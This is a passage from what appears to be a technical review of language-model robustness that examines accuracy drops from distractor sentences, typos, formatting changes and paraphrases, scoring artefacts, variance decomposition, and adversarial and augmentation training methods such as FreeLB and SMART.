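| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9% | 77.4% | 72.6% | 66.2% | 62.8% | 57.2% | 71.6% |
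| Llama-3-8B | 70.0% | 61.6% | 58.2% | 55.0% | 52.3% | 48.3% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5% | 47.5% | 38.9% | 33.2% | 26.2% | 12.0% | 39.6% |

Models differ in how much accuracy they lose and when they lose it. The first added sentence causes about half of o3's total loss and two-thirds of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and both then decline slowly. Gemma-2-2B loses 16 points after the first sentence and another 35 by the last level. Accuracy before any text is added is a poor predictor of these losses, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts within 3 points of GPT-4o and ends 25 points behind.

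Sentences with numbers lowered every model's accuracy more than sentences without them, but the two sets also differed in source and style. The number-free sentences came from a pool of 20 general facts, while the others came from different GSM8K problems and read like part of a word problem. Some of the borrowed sentences may have changed the correct answer, as "She gives half of them to her friends" would in the pencil problem. Sun and colleagues describe inspecting the 20 facts but mention no such check for the borrowed sentences. If some do change the answer, the share of faulty items grows with each added sentence, which makes accuracy appear to fall faster than it does.

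The scoring method may account for some of the measured drop in accuracy. In one published example, the question asks how many ruined castles in Scotland are unmanned, and the added sentences describe a payment plan and four people with paintball guns. o3 correctly found 44 castles, then totalled the payments and counted the guns. A scoring program that takes the last number in the reply as the answer would mark it wrong.

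On AIME25, a set of competition problems, o3 fell from 88.7% to 80.7% at the highest level with numbers. That is a larger drop than on GSM8K, but AIME25 has only 30 problems, so 8 points amounts to two or three of them.

### Does more reasoning help?

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to identify a detail as irrelevant, but also to use it in the calculation. The best evidence comes from running the same model on the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports such a test using a very weak distractor, up to 10,000 tokens of made-up words placed before the question.

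With reasoning switched off, adding distracting text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, after a correction for random variation between repeated answers. Raising reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced this loss, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce it further. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its loss on the worst-affected tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

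In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets with added distractors: random documents, unrelated chat histories, or text written to look relevant to the question. When distractors were present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them.

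The headline drop of "up to 80%" is a relative drop in the harmonic mean of the 11 scores, which a single score near zero can pull down almost by itself. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for which one score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative drop of 45%. The effect also varied by task. Look-alike text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.5 points on AIME25 but by 51 points on a test that requires combining facts from several documents.

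Studies disagree on whether reasoning models lose less accuracy than other models. Sun and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is trained to reason at length, lost more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the highest level of distraction. It lost 32 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 27 when the added text contained numbers, and they lost 17 and 4 points when it didn't. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, found the opposite when they filled up to 90% of each model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) with unrelated documents. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost only 3.6. They used 56 problems per test, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

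Some reasoning therefore seems to help against meaningless filler, but more reasoning seems to add little benefit. None of these studies varied reasoning effort alone for distracting text that resembles the question, so its effect there is still uncertain.

### Would a careful reader use the added detail?

The strongest dispute about distractor tests is whether the added details are really irrelevant. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, which adds statements that seem relevant to a maths problem but do not affect the intended answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and *GSM-Symbolic* presents this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

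Suppose the pencil problem also mentions that 3 of Maria's remaining pencils are broken. The intended answer to "How many does she keep?" is still 19, but someone who assumes she throws the broken ones away might answer 16. School problems rarely include a number for no reason, so looking for a use for every number is a sensible habit.

The way a prompt introduces the text can encourage this. Chatziveroglou and colleagues told models that the unrelated documents were context they "may find useful" for answering the question.

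Telling the model to avoid that habit restored only some of the lost accuracy. Shi and colleagues added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to GSM-IC prompts, and Codex rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the 22.6 points it had lost. If the habit explained most of the drop, the instruction should have restored most of the accuracy. The habit may explain some of the drop, but Codex also had trouble telling which information was irrelevant.

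Testers can also write distractors that leave the correct answer unambiguous. *DAGGER* (2026) introduces DistractMath-BN, a set of maths problems in Bangla whose distractors include events with no net effect. In the pencil problem, Maria might lend out two pencils and get them back. The model then has an extra step to follow, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from the harder problem.

### Separating length from distraction

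Added text makes the prompt longer, and models may do worse on longer prompts whatever they contain. The standard control is to add neutral filler of the same length as the distractor. The drop in accuracy with filler estimates the effect of length, and any further drop with the distractor comes from its content.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, applied this control to NoOp problems. The original dataset is not public, so they built a new one from clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed and a person selected. For each clause, they wrote a filler of the same length that reused its numbers in a harmless description. Llama-3.3-70B, reasoning step by step, lost about 5 points with this filler, roughly half its drop on the NoOp version. Filler without digits caused no measurable drop.

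When one clause is added, its length barely lowers accuracy. The presence of extra numbers accounts for about half the drop, and the clause's apparent meaning accounts for the rest. The relevance objection still applies to the part due to apparent meaning, because Qu and Gomes chose the clauses to be plausible enough to distract.

They also looked for the source of the errors in the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. They identified 134 heads that reduced the model's use of the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads. This suggests that many failures begin when the model selects which operations to perform, and that about a fifth are so marginal that an arbitrary change inside the model can correct them.

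The accuracy lost to added length alone can grow as more is added. *Back to the Question* (2026) added irrelevant images to the prompts of three models that answer questions about pictures. One distractor image lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and five lowered it by 13.3. Controls of matched length lowered it by 0.9 and 3.2 points, so length explained about a quarter of the drop in both cases.

Accuracy also depends on the order of the sentences. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open-weight models a maths problem alongside several others, then repeated the target question and told the models to answer only that one. Accuracy was 89.5% when each problem's sentences were kept together and 55.1% when the sentences of all the problems were mixed, with the same content and length. GSM-DC shuffles its distractors among the relevant sentences,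 so its curves combine the effect of extra facts with the effect of interruptions. Separating the two would require a comparison with filler placed in the same positions.

### Comparing models with human solvers

Comparing models with people can help show whether a particular distracting detail is fair, which adding filler can't do. Shi and colleagues cite psychology studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, less accurate at solving problems. A drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model reasons differently from a person.

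People who check these datasets usually judge whether the altered problem is valid. For *Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?* (2024), three annotators with training in mathematics judged whether lengthened problems were still clear and solvable and had the same answer. This check can catch a changed answer, but someone looking for faults reads differently from someone trying to solve the problem.

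A better control would give the original problems to one group of people and the altered versions to another, without mentioning distractors, and compare the drop in people's accuracy with the model's. If many people answer 16 to the problem with the broken pencils, the tester should rewrite or remove it. If nearly everyone answers 19 and the model answers 16, the relevance objection fails for that problem.

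## How typos and formatting affect accuracy, and how much is scoring error

Heavy typos lower most models' accuracy by about 3 to 11 percentage points. Formatting changes can appear to lower it far more, but many of the largest drops probably occur because scoring programs fail to recognise correct answers. Unlike distractors, typos and formatting changes add no facts that could mislead the model, so a real drop means the model had trouble reading the question or following the prompt.

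### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, searched systematically for formats that raise or lower a model's accuracy. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage" or "Answer", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. They counted two formats as equivalent if they differed only in separators, spacing, capitalization or the numbering of list items, as "Question: ... Answer: ..." and "QUESTION - ... ANSWER - ..." do.

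The team measured the spread, which is accuracy with the best format minus accuracy with the worst. Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so they used a bandit algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and the uncertainty in that estimate. It draws a plausible accuracy for each format, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates the estimate. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the evaluations equally among formats came within 4 points.

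On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread in accuracy across ten random formats was 7.5 points. The largest spread reported for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

These are old models, and the spread between the best and worst formats is larger than the loss a typical user would see. Because it compares two extremes, the spread grows as testers add formats, and some of it is due to chance. Suppose ten formats were equally good, but for any two of them, one was right and the other wrong on a random 20% of 1,000 questions. The expected spread would still be about 3 percentage points.

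Sclar and colleagues also found that the number of formatting edits does not measure perturbation strength. They made one small change to a format, then a second, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were ordered at random. A robustness curve against the number of such edits would therefore have no consistent slope.

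The spread also depended on the scoring method. The main results use probability ranking, which selects the allowed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. When written replies were instead marked correct only if they began with the right answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy under this second method correlated with how often the model gave any valid answer (0.64 to 0.96).

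In one task with four possible labels, the better prompt format depended on the method used to read the model's answer. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under probability ranking but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% under the written-reply method, apparently with the same model.

### Drops by type of change

*Brittlebench* covers more kinds of change and newer models, though its October 2026 revision still uses Claude Opus 4.5 and an August 2025 version of GPT-5, both since superseded. The team tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. They grouped the changes by the part of the prompt affected:

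- Word-level changes are typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of spaces at random points.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The main figure for each group is the drop from its most damaging change, averaged over the six benchmarks. The table gives these drops in percentage points for prompts without worked examples, along with the mean of the six word-level drops. A negative drop is an improvement.

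| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level, worst | Word-level, mean | Padding, worst | Augmentation, worst | Paraphrase, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
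| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 5.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 5.8 | 21.6 | 14.8 | −1.8 |

The mean drop from word-level changes is between a third and two-thirds of the worst one. The drops from different kinds of padding vary even more. Putting quotation marks around the prompts lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, by about 21 points, which is the team's most quoted result. Adding spaces lowered the same model's score by only 3.6 points, and adding line breaks lowered it by 3.3. Spaces raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.5 points.

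Typos were the most damaging word-level change for six of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more accuracy from runs of spaces (6.5 points) than from typos (4.3 points). The default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error, so most users would see smaller losses.

GPT-5 lost 3.7 points when the only change was a space around each punctuation mark, while the other models lost about 1 point or less. It also lost 4.0 points with an added persona and 4.6 to 5.7 with paraphrases. Such similar losses from different changes suggest a common cause, perhaps in how the team ran or scored the altered prompts. The average loss also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the team resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's worst paraphrase drop ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

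The 63% figure for changed model rankings also comes from *Brittlebench*. It includes any change in the order of six open-weight models, even a swap between two closely matched ones, so any given pair would swap less often.

### Adding more typos or more symbols

*Brittlebench* also varied the number of changes for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos were added, but stayed roughly stable or fluctuated slightly with extra spaces and line breaks. Adding a few quotation marks had little effect, but accuracy dropped more sharply when there were many.

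Kodavali and Singh (2026) ran a similar test in *LANTERN*. They put typos in 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in each question and tested 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows MMLU results for four of these models. The last column gives the results when they instead doubled a letter in half the words.

| Model | No typos | 10% of words | 30% | 50% | 50%, doubled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
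| Phi-4 | 76.9% | 74.6% | 72.5% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.7% | 65.9% | 62.0% | 58.1% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.0% | 66.2% | 63.4% | 60.9% | 65.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.8% | 61.0% | 59.4% | 58.3% | 60.1% |

All four models lost more accuracy per altered word over the first 10% of words altered than over the rest. Their curves are still much closer to straight lines than that of BERT, most of whose loss came from one edit. Doubling a letter reduced accuracy less than half as much as an ordinary typo, perhaps because the word keeps all its original letters in order and is easier to recognise. A curve for "typos" should therefore be labelled with the kind of typo.

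Accuracy on GPQA showed no clear trend. Phi-4 fell from 41.3% to 38.4% with the first typos and then stayed near 38%. This version of GPQA has 448 questions, so changes of a point or two could easily be chance.

One result looks like a scoring or set-up fault. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on the original questions and 22.2% with typos in a tenth of the words. Typos shouldn't triple a model's accuracy, and the original score is below chance, so a fault in the typo-free test is a likelier explanation than the robustness Kodavali and Singh describe.

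Combining two changes can lower accuracy much more than either alone. On MMLU, pairs of *Brittlebench* perturbations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points, and one change rarely offset the other. The order mattered because the second change acts on the output of the first. For example, splitting words and then merging some of them produces different text from merging first. These results cover only one model on one benchmark, and Qwen3-8B is unusually sensitive to quotation marks, so other models may lose less.

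### Reasoning and spelling correction

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the accuracy loss only slightly. *Brittlebench* tested Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces. Without written reasoning, the model's accuracy fell 2.79 points, from 92.00% to 89.21%. With reasoning, it fell 2.38 points, from 93.02% to 90.64%. Reasoning raised accuracy on clean questions by about a point but reduced the drop by only 0.41 points.

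The same three changes lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, nearly twice the drop in the reasoning test. In the reasoning test, the team left out any question for which a program couldn't extract an answer. They also appear to have pooled all the questions, which gives most of the weight to MMLU, the largest benchmark. The published figures don't separate these two effects. If the exclusions account for much of the difference, many of Claude's apparent errors in the main test were answers the program couldn't read.

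Correcting the text first may help more than asking for step-by-step reasoning alone. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) scrambled or replaced letters in arithmetic problems for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is much older than current models. Average accuracy over six datasets fell from 84.3% to 77.5%. It rose to 82.2% when a model corrected each question and then answered it with an automatically written instruction, and to 80.2% with step-by-step reasoning and no correction. The 82.2% score used a specially tuned prompt, while the original 84.3% used a plain one, so some of the recovery may come from better instructions rather than corrected spelling.

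### Splitting item difficulty from prompt sensitivity

A model's right and wrong answers vary for two reasons that a single accuracy figure doesn't separate: some questions are harder than others, and the same question can come out differently under different prompts. The *Brittlebench* team score each answer $Y$ as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then split its variance over questions $D$ and prompt versions $P$:

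$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

An invented example with four questions and four versions of each:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
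| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The prompt part of the variance is the average of the last column, 0.125. The item part is the variance of the four shares (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0), which is also 0.125. The total is 0.25, so half of the variance comes from the prompt. The team call this share the brittleness score.

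By this measure, prompt changes account for roughly half the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They account for over half on MMLU and GPQA, but differences in question difficulty contribute more on the other four benchmarks.

A model can have a high brittleness score even if few of its answers change. Suppose one model gets 92 of 100 questions right in all four versions and fails each of the other 8 in just one version. Its accuracy is 98% and its brittleness score is 77%. Another model always gets 50 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 60% and its brittleness score is 21%, although more than twice as many of its answers depend on the prompt. The score is a share of total variance, so the first model's is higher because it has so little variance from other sources.

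The prompt part also contains sampling noise, because the team ran each version only once. Suppose the model has an even chance of answering questions 2 and 3 correctly however they are worded. One run could produce exactly the table above, and the calculation would attribute all the variation within those questions to the prompt. With several runs $R$ of each version, testers could separate a third term:

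$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big].$$

The last term is the noise between runs. The team therefore describe their prompt figure as an upper bound.

*JudgeSense* (2026) adds the missing control for random variation in a test of models that grade other models' answers. It gives the grader each item twice with the same instructions and twice with reworded ones, then subtracts the disagreement between identical requests from the disagreement between reworded ones. Rewording still changed the verdicts more than random variation did, especially when the grader had to give a rating rather than make a choice.

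### How scoring can turn right answers into wrong ones

More runs would not remove scoring errors. If a padded prompt leads a model to write a correct answer in a form the scoring program can't parse, the program marks it wrong on every run, and the variance split counts the drop in score as prompt sensitivity.

Hua and colleagues tested how much the scoring method matters, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

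Likelihood scoring, also called probability ranking, compares the probabilities of the answer options and doesn't use a written reply. One template included the instruction to answer "I have chosen option [choice]". A reply in that format starts with "I", so the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first word may be a poor guide to which option the model would choose. The lowest accuracy, 25%, is what random guessing among four options would give.

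Word matching causes a similar problem for written answers. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the word-matching program gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the answer key says "50 years". Replacing it with a model judge raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, where the scoring program already accepted equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference (0.96 in both cases).

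For the multiple-choice tests, switching from likelihood scoring to a judge also let the model write a full reply. The smaller standard deviation shows that likelihood scoring was unreliable with these templates, but not how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the written reply.

The team checked the judge against three students, who marked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdict agreed closely with the judge overall (kappa 0.92), though less well on NarrativeQA (0.67). In the students' marking, 73% of questions had the same result under every template, including 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA.

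Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates hardly matter. That seems right for average accuracy, but 27% of the questions still had at least one flip. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved, while 14% of its sampled answers switched between right and wrong. Those switches would matter to someone who needs the same answer every time.

Ranking problems also persisted on GPQA, the hardest test. With the judge, the correlation between rankings was 0.90 for all seven models but only 0.50 for the four open-weight ones. Wide gaps between strong and weak models inflate the seven-model figure.

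The multiple-choice templates left the question unchanged, so the study didn't directly test typos, split words or paraphrased questions. Even a good judge can't recover accuracy lost because a model misread the question.

### Which drops look real

*Brittlebench* lets models write a reply, but its scoring program counts only an answer inside a specified tag. Several results suggest that models often failed to use the tag. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and was surrounded by quotation marks. Guessing would score about 20 to 25%, so it is much more likely that the program couldn't read roughly half or more of the model's answers than that the model somehow avoided the right option.

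The GSM8K results also suggest scoring error. Llama-3.3-70B scored only 53.8% on the clean problems, whereas Thakur and colleagues measured 82.6% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Adding material such as a persona raised Llama-3.3-70B's score by 12 points, and padding lowered Qwen3-32B's from 65.1% to 20.5%. Blank lines or quotation marks could easily change where a capable model puts the final number, but they seem unlikely to make it so much worse at arithmetic.

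On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the damaged words into its code. In one example, it split the variable name "number" in two, and the program wouldn't run. The failure matters to anyone who wants working code, but the model's logic was sound. HumanEval also supplies the beginning of each program, so if a perturbation breaks that part or changes the name that the automatic tests look for, even a correct continuation may fail.

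The typo results deserve more trust because heavy character errors usually lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points in *Brittlebench*, in Kodavali and Singh, and in Mu and colleagues, even though the three used different questions, models and set-ups. Typos in the question also shouldn't stop a model from using an answer tag, although they may do so indirectly. Rescoring the saved *Brittlebench* replies with a model judge would show how much of each drop is scoring error, without running the tested models again.

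### Do paraphrases change answers more than formatting does?

In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases did less harm than padding for every model except GPT-5. Zhang and Guo (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *AgentDiff*. They tested agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps, on GSM8K, MATH, and HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than reordering, formatting and distractors did.

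Zhang and Guo use a different measure, counting every answer that differs from the agent's original answer, whether right or wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right at first, and a paraphrase turns 10 of them wrong, corrects 8 others and replaces 12 wrong answers with different wrong ones. The answer has changed on 30 questions, but accuracy has dropped by only 2 points. Small models that are often wrong, like many of those in this study, can change many answers this way with little loss of accuracy. A model that starts at 95% accuracy would lose at least 10 points if 20% of its answers changed. The choice of measure could therefore explain much of the conflict for weak models but not for strong ones.

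Severity matching explains almost none of it, because the gap Zhang and Guo found was already 18.9 points before they matched changes by edit distance. Their formatting changes had an average normalised edit distance of 0.08, against 0.48 for their paraphrases. Few formatting changes would therefore have had a paraphrase to match, so the matched result mostly compares rewording with reordering and distractors. Matching *Brittlebench* the same way would mean adding more padding, which would probably make paraphrases look even milder by comparison.

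The tasks don't explain the gap well either. Half of the set-ups asked only for step-by-step reasoning, and the gap was not significantly different for agents that could also take actions. Zhang and Guo repeated the test on the same three benchmarks with a new model, Qwen2.5-14B, and more questions, and the average gap was about 1 point. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which tests agents on more realistic work, found that the most damaging kind of change depended on the task environment, so perhaps neither ordering holds generally.

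The quality of the paraphrases is a more likely cause. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote the agent study's paraphrases, and another Qwen model checked them. GPT-4o wrote those in *Brittlebench*, and human raters scored them highly. A small model is more likely to change a question's meaning by accident, while fixed rules produced the reordering, formatting and distractors. Faulty paraphrases would therefore widen the gap, and matching by edit distance wouldn't remove them.

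The size of the gap is also doubtful. It falls to 11.1 points without the Qwen models. For both averages to be correct, the 20 Qwen set-ups must have an average gap of about 40 points, yet the new Qwen model had almost none. When a model from another company re-judged a sample of the decisions, it agreed only moderately with the first judge (kappa 0.50), and the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 set-ups.

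The counts also conflict. Zhang and Guo report a positive gap in 64 of 68 set-ups, but a separate table shows one in only 14 of 28 set-ups from the original group. If those 28 are among the 68 and the gap is calculated the same way, at most 54 of the 68 can have a positive gap. The 20-point gap is therefore too uncertain to overturn the finding that well-checked paraphrases usually do little harm to average accuracy.

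## How to train a model against perturbations

A developer who knows which perturbations lower a model's accuracy can train the model on perturbed inputs. Methods differ in how they choose those inputs and in whether they reward correct answers, the same answer across versions of an input, or both.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training for text uses the objective that Mądry and colleagues wrote down for images, but with a set of permitted texts in place of a limit on pixel values:

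$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in P(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is its correct answer, and $P(x)$ is the set of versions of the question that the developer permits. As before, the inner search finds the version with the highest loss $L$, and the outer update adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower that loss.

Perturbation augmentation replaces the search with a draw from a fixed source of perturbed versions, $Q(x)$:

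$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q(x)}\, L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

Suppose a model's loss on the pencil problem is 0.2 when the problem is paraphrased, 0.3 with typos and 1.6 with a distractor. Adversarial training targets worst-case accuracy, so it updates the model on the distractor version, which has the highest loss. Augmentation targets average-case accuracy by drawing all three versions equally often. It minimizes their average loss, which is 0.7 here, but two-thirds of its updates use versions the model already handles well.

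Developers don't always use the terms this way. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes "adversarial training" for a program that detects harmful instructions hidden in documents. The team asked a language model for three rewrites of each instruction in each of seven styles, then discarded duplicates and replies they couldn't parse. They kept the rest whether or not they fooled the detector, so this is perturbation augmentation, as is the fine-tuning on paraphrased benchmark questions in *RoParQ* (2025). The input-space and embedding-space methods below are adversarial because they search for failures. Consistency training changes the loss rather than the choice of inputs, so developers can combine it with either approach.

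### Searching over real text

In input-space training, the search changes the text itself. Michel and colleagues trained a translation model this way, repeating these steps for every batch of sentences:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each word's embedding would affect the model's error.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible substitution would raise the error. For a word with embedding $w_i$ and a replacement with embedding $\hat{w}$, the estimate is $(\hat{w} - w_i)^{\top} \nabla_{w_i} L_{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how likely the model is to get each word of the translation wrong.
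3. Rule out substitutions that are likely to change the meaning. The team's rule allowed only misspellings, made by swapping letters inside a word or, if that failed, repeating its last letter.
4. Make the three remaining substitutions with the highest estimates.
5. Update the model on a mixture of the clean loss and the loss on the perturbed sentence $x'$:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,L(\theta, x, y) + a\,L(\theta, x', y).$$

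The team tried $a = 0.5$, which weights the two equally, and $a = 1$, which trains on perturbed sentences only.

Suppose that before an update, a model gives the answer 19 a probability of 0.90 on the original pencil problem and 0.30 on a misspelled version. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.105 on the original and 1.204 on the misspelled version. With $a = 0.5$, the mixed loss is 0.655.

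Suppose that raising one parameter increases the clean loss at a rate of 0.2 and reduces the perturbed loss at a rate of 1.0. The slope of the mixed loss is then 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the parameter by 0.04. The clean loss rises to about 0.113, the perturbed loss falls to 1.164, and the mixed loss falls to 0.639.

The model gets slightly worse on the original but improves by more on the misspelled version. If $a$ were below one-sixth, the slope would instead be positive, so the update would lower the parameter and make the model worse on the misspelled version.

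The rule in step 3 matters because the update assumes the old answer is still correct. Without the rule, the search turned the French for "Why do this?" into something like "building do this?" Training on that pair teaches the model to translate "building" as "why". A model trained only on such sentences got worse at translating ordinary ones.

### Why the search is expensive

A gradient can only estimate the effect of a word swap, because no text lies halfway between two words. To be sure of finding the worst version of a sentence, a developer would have to run the model on every version. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) note in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ candidate replacements for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. For the 26-word pencil problem with five candidates per word, that is $6^{26}$,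 or about 170 billion billion. Allowing up to three replacements still leaves about 333,000 versions of one question, and the hardest one may change after every update. The developer also has to check that each version keeps the same answer.

Practical searches therefore use shortcuts. A greedy search, for example, fixes the most damaging replacement before it looks for the next one. Michel and colleagues instead picked all three substitutions at once from a single gradient, which kept training time under twice the usual. Their method could miss substitutions that do harm only in combination.

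### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Because these numbers can change by any amount, a search for perturbations can follow the gradient directly instead of guessing which word to try. Embedding-space training adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings $X$ and limits its size to a budget $\varepsilon$.

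An early method of this kind came from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, who applied it to models such as BERT. They wanted higher accuracy on ordinary inputs rather than protection against attacks. FreeLB starts from a small random $\delta$ and takes several steps of the form

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ shrinks any perturbation that has gone over budget. If the budget is 1 and a step takes $\delta$ to a length of 1.25, the projection multiplies it by 0.8.

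Computing the gradient for $\delta$ also gives the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Older methods discarded the parameter gradients from all but the last step. FreeLB averages the parameter gradients over all the steps and then updates the model once, so the model trains on several perturbed copies of each input.

*SMART* (2019) changed what the inner search looks for. As *BERTer* (2024) writes it out, the training objective is

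$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i';\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

$L(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss on clean inputs, $f$ is the model's output, $\ell$ measures how much two outputs differ, and $\lambda$ weights the added term. FreeLB searches for the perturbation that makes the correct answer least likely, while SMART searches for the one that changes the output most, whether or not the output was right. If the model gets the clean input wrong, the added term pulls the perturbed output towards the same mistake, and only $L(\theta)$ can correct it. SMART is therefore both adversarial training and consistency training.

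### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

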